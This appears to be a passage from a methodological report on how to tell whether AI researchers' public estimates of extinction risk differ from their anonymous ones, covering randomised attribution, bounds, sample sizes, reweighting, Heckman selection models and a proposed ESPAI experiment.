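### Randomising the invitation

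Organisers who want to learn about people unwilling to be named can instead randomise the invitation, inviting half the sample to a survey that publishes names and half to one that doesn't. They then report how many people in each half refused and what the others answered. The difference in refusals shows how many people attribution puts off. But the difference in answers again reflects both reporting and selection, so the organisers can only bound the reporting gap.

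Suppose researchers invite 2,000 people to each survey. In the anonymous one, 300 people answer, with a mean estimate of 14%, and in the named one, 240 answer, with a mean of 9.5%. Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful because at least 85% of the answers are missing from each survey. Trimming gives narrower bounds by assuming that attribution can only deter people from answering, so everyone who answers by name would also have answered anonymously.

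On that assumption, about 240 of the 300 anonymous respondents would also have answered by name, and 60 wouldn't. The organisers don't know which 60, so they calculate the anonymous mean first without the 60 highest answers, which gives 5%, and then without the 60 lowest, which gives about 16.3%. Among people who would answer either way, the reporting gap therefore lies between −6.8 and +4.5 points.

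This range includes the true value, zero, but is too wide to settle the dispute. If 285 people had answered by name instead of 240, the range would be only about 2.4 points wide. The assumption could also be wrong, since some people might answer a survey only if it gave them credit for their views.

How many people refuse probably depends on what the organisers publish. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied five journals before and during a trial in which the journals published their referees' reports, and found no significant fall in referees' willingness to review.

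The organisers can also ask people why they refused. In the 1999 BMJ trial, 9 of the 44 people who declined in the named arm said they did so mainly because they opposed open review in principle. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* (2020) uses a short opt-out survey for a similar purpose. People who don't reply at all would still be missing.

### How many people it takes

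With σ as the standard deviation of the answers and d as the difference the study is meant to detect, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

If the standard deviation is 25 points, an experiment needs about 392 people per arm, or 784 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 98 per arm. A study that pairs each expert's two answers might need only about 71 people to detect a 5-point difference.

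Asking a related question before the draw, such as when respondents expect human-level AI, would reduce the sample size needed. If the answers correlated at 0.5 with the risk figures, adjusting for them would lower it to about 294 per arm.

### Weighting the figures that exist

No published study appears to have run this experiment on AI risk. Without one, an analyst can adjust existing figures for differences between public speakers and survey respondents in seniority, employer, field and region. One method is to give more weight to respondents who resemble the speakers, until the two groups have the same mix of those characteristics. The weighted survey mean is then used in place of the speakers' missing anonymous mean, E(A | V=1). Matching works similarly, by pairing each speaker with the most similar respondents.

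In the earlier example, the 10% of survey respondents who work on AI safety give an average estimate of 50%, while everyone else averages 12.5%, for a survey mean of about 16%. If 60% of the public speakers work on safety, reweighting the survey to match gives a mean of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 12.5, or 35%. With a public mean of 41%, the gap shrinks from about 25 points to 6.

Those 6 points are the reporting gap only if speakers would give the same anonymous answers, on average, as silent colleagues with the same characteristics. This assumption fails when people's estimates affect whether they speak publicly. For example, a company might have 100 equally senior engineers in one field, of whom 80 are calm and put the risk at 5%, and 20 are alarmed and put it at 50%. Their mean estimate is 14%. If 4 calm engineers and 8 alarmed ones speak publicly, and all are honest, the speakers' mean is 35%.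 Weighting can't remove any of the 21-point difference, because the engineers are identical on every characteristic it uses, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly attribute the whole difference to exaggeration.

The usual characteristics also predict opinion rather poorly. Industry researchers and academics had the same median in ESPAI's 2023 wave, for example, so weighting by employer would probably change little. If the gap remains after weighting, an analyst could wrongly conclude that selection is unimportant. Some speakers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, also have no good match among survey respondents.

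### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model for data in which the outcome is related to whether anyone observes it. The classic example is wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. For public risk figures, a simple version has two equations:

P = μ + u

V = 1 if c + e > 0

Here μ is the mean figure that the whole profession would give publicly, and u is the difference between one expert's figure and that mean. The number c is higher when it is easier to speak, and e covers everything else that makes an expert more or less likely to do so. The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, in which e has a standard deviation of 1. If u has standard deviation σ and its correlation with e is ρ, the speakers' mean is:

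E(P | V=1) = μ + ρσ × λ(c)

The function λ grows as speaking becomes rarer. It is 1.755 when 10% of experts speak and 2.665 when 1% do.

The mean figure among speakers can't by itself determine both μ and ρσ. Estimating both requires a variable that affects whether people speak but is unrelated to what they believe. Suppose reporters phone a random half of the profession, and 10% of the people they phone give a figure, compared with 1% of the rest. The figures average 30% among speakers who were phoned and 36% among speakers who weren't. The difference of 6 points equals ρσ × (2.665 − 1.755), so ρσ is about 6.6. The profession's mean is then 36 − 6.6 × 2.665, or about 18%.

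This is almost the same as the latest ESPAI mean of 18.3%. If survey respondents were representative, the match would suggest that researchers as a whole would give about the same average figure publicly as anonymously, even though the speakers' average is much higher.

Without such a variable, software can still produce an estimate, but the estimate then depends on assuming a normal distribution, and ESPAI's answers are too skewed to fit one.

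Real variables rarely meet the requirement. Contact with a reporter, for example, seldom happens by chance. SMARTmania describes how Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recruited current and former AI lab employees for the filmed interviews it released in 2026. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Contact with this interviewer was clearly not independent of concern about AI. A reporter who drew names at random would avoid this problem but would be running an experiment.

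An employer's media policy affects who speaks, but people choose employers partly because of their beliefs. A sudden change in policy would be more useful, because the same people would work there just before and just after it. But the event that prompted the change, such as an accident or a resignation, could also change what the staff believe.

Fluency in English probably makes it easier to talk to international media, but both fluency and ESPAI's risk figures are related to where people studied.

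An anonymous survey could test some of these variables, for example by asking whether a reporter had ever contacted the respondent. If people who said yes gave different risk figures from people who said no, chance contact would fail as a variable for Heckman's model. Similar figures would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show what people who ignored the survey believe.

### What voting records make possible

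Survey researchers can separate selection from misreporting when they can look up the true answers. For *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents* (2010), Tourangeau, Groves and Redline invited known voters and nonvoters to take a survey that included questions about voting. Nonvoters are less likely than voters to take surveys, and some who take them falsely say they voted.

Suppose records show that 50% of the people invited to a survey voted and that 60% of those who responded voted, but 72% of respondents say they voted. Nonresponse then raises the survey figure by 10 points, and misreporting raises it by another 12. In the actual study, both errors contributed to a very large overall bias.

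Tourangeau, Groves and Redline also described the survey to some people as being about politics, which they thought would increase both errors. Only the nonresponse bias was larger, and the difference was marginally significant. This weakly supports ESPAI's practice of not mentioning risk in its invitations. *Effects of Nonresponse, Measurement, and Coverage Bias in Survey Estimates of Voting* used records in a similar way for 3,000 households around Boston. It also found bias from nonresponse and inaccurate answers, and from people missing from the sampling frame.

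Nobody records what researchers believe about the risk of extinction from AI, as officials record who voted. Even knowing whether AI eventually causes extinction wouldn't show whether a researcher who said 10% in 2026 really believed it. Survey organisers can only check related facts, such as whether a respondent who claims to have published an estimate actually did.

### A study that ESPAI could run

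The next ESPAI wave could include the attribution experiment at little extra cost. It would survey authors from the same six venues as before: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Portfolio reports that the latest wave received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

If the next wave had 1,580 usable respondents and half of them agreed to random assignment, each arm would have 395 people, just above the 392 needed to detect a 5-point gap. The 50% acceptance rate is a guess. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) names 26 participants who agreed to be identified, including the philosopher David Chalmers, but it is much easier to agree to be listed in the acknowledgements than to have your name attached to your estimate. If only a quarter of ESPAI's respondents agreed, the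 smallest gap the study could reliably detect would be about 7 points.

Everyone would type in an answer to ESPAI's general extinction question. Grace says the organisers refined their questions by listening to test respondents think aloud, and have kept the wording almost identical between waves. Respondents would then say whether their number was their own impression or took other people's views into account, because attribution might change which kind of number they give.

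Before being asked the question, respondents would say whether they accepted random assignment to a named or anonymous arm. Those who refused would answer anonymously, so the survey would still record their views. Those who accepted would learn their arm before answering. The organisers would publish the named figures with affiliations on a date set in advance. Participants could withdraw, and the organisers would report how many did so in each arm.

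A large bonus for accepting the draw might backfire. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (2020) discusses the concern that extraordinary efforts to raise response rates can increase a survey's total error, because reluctant respondents may answer less accurately.

The organisers would preregister the main analysis, which would subtract the anonymous arm's mean from the named arm's. With 395 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on this difference would be about 3.5 points either way. They would also compare the spread of answers in each arm, because the means could match even if many people had changed their answers. This could happen if calm researchers raised their public figures while alarmed ones lowered theirs. Braghieri's students showed a similar pattern, with the difference between liberals and everyone else one and a half times as large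 in private as in public.

Finally, the organisers would compare the anonymous arm with the people who refused the draw, to see how willingness to be named varies with opinion.

| Named arm minus anonymous arm | People who refused the draw, compared with the anonymous arm | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points higher | About the same | Researchers exaggerate under their own names |
| 8 points lower | About the same | Researchers understate under their own names |
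| No difference | About the same | Attribution has little effect on average, either on answers or on who is willing to be named |
| No difference | 10 points higher | Willing researchers are consistent, but worried ones avoid being named |
| No difference | 10 points lower | Willing researchers are consistent, but calm ones avoid being named |

The last row would best fit today's higher public average, with no exaggeration involved. The row above it would partly support Jacob Coxon's view that the public hears too little of researchers' fears, although the cause would be researchers staying silent rather than softening their figures.

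However, Coxon's complaint was about executives and senior researchers at AI companies, and ESPAI reaches few of them. They also speak to a much larger audience than a table of 395 names would attract, so finding no difference among ordinary authors would be only weak evidence against him. The organisers could recruit company staff as a separate group, but with 100 people in each arm, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.
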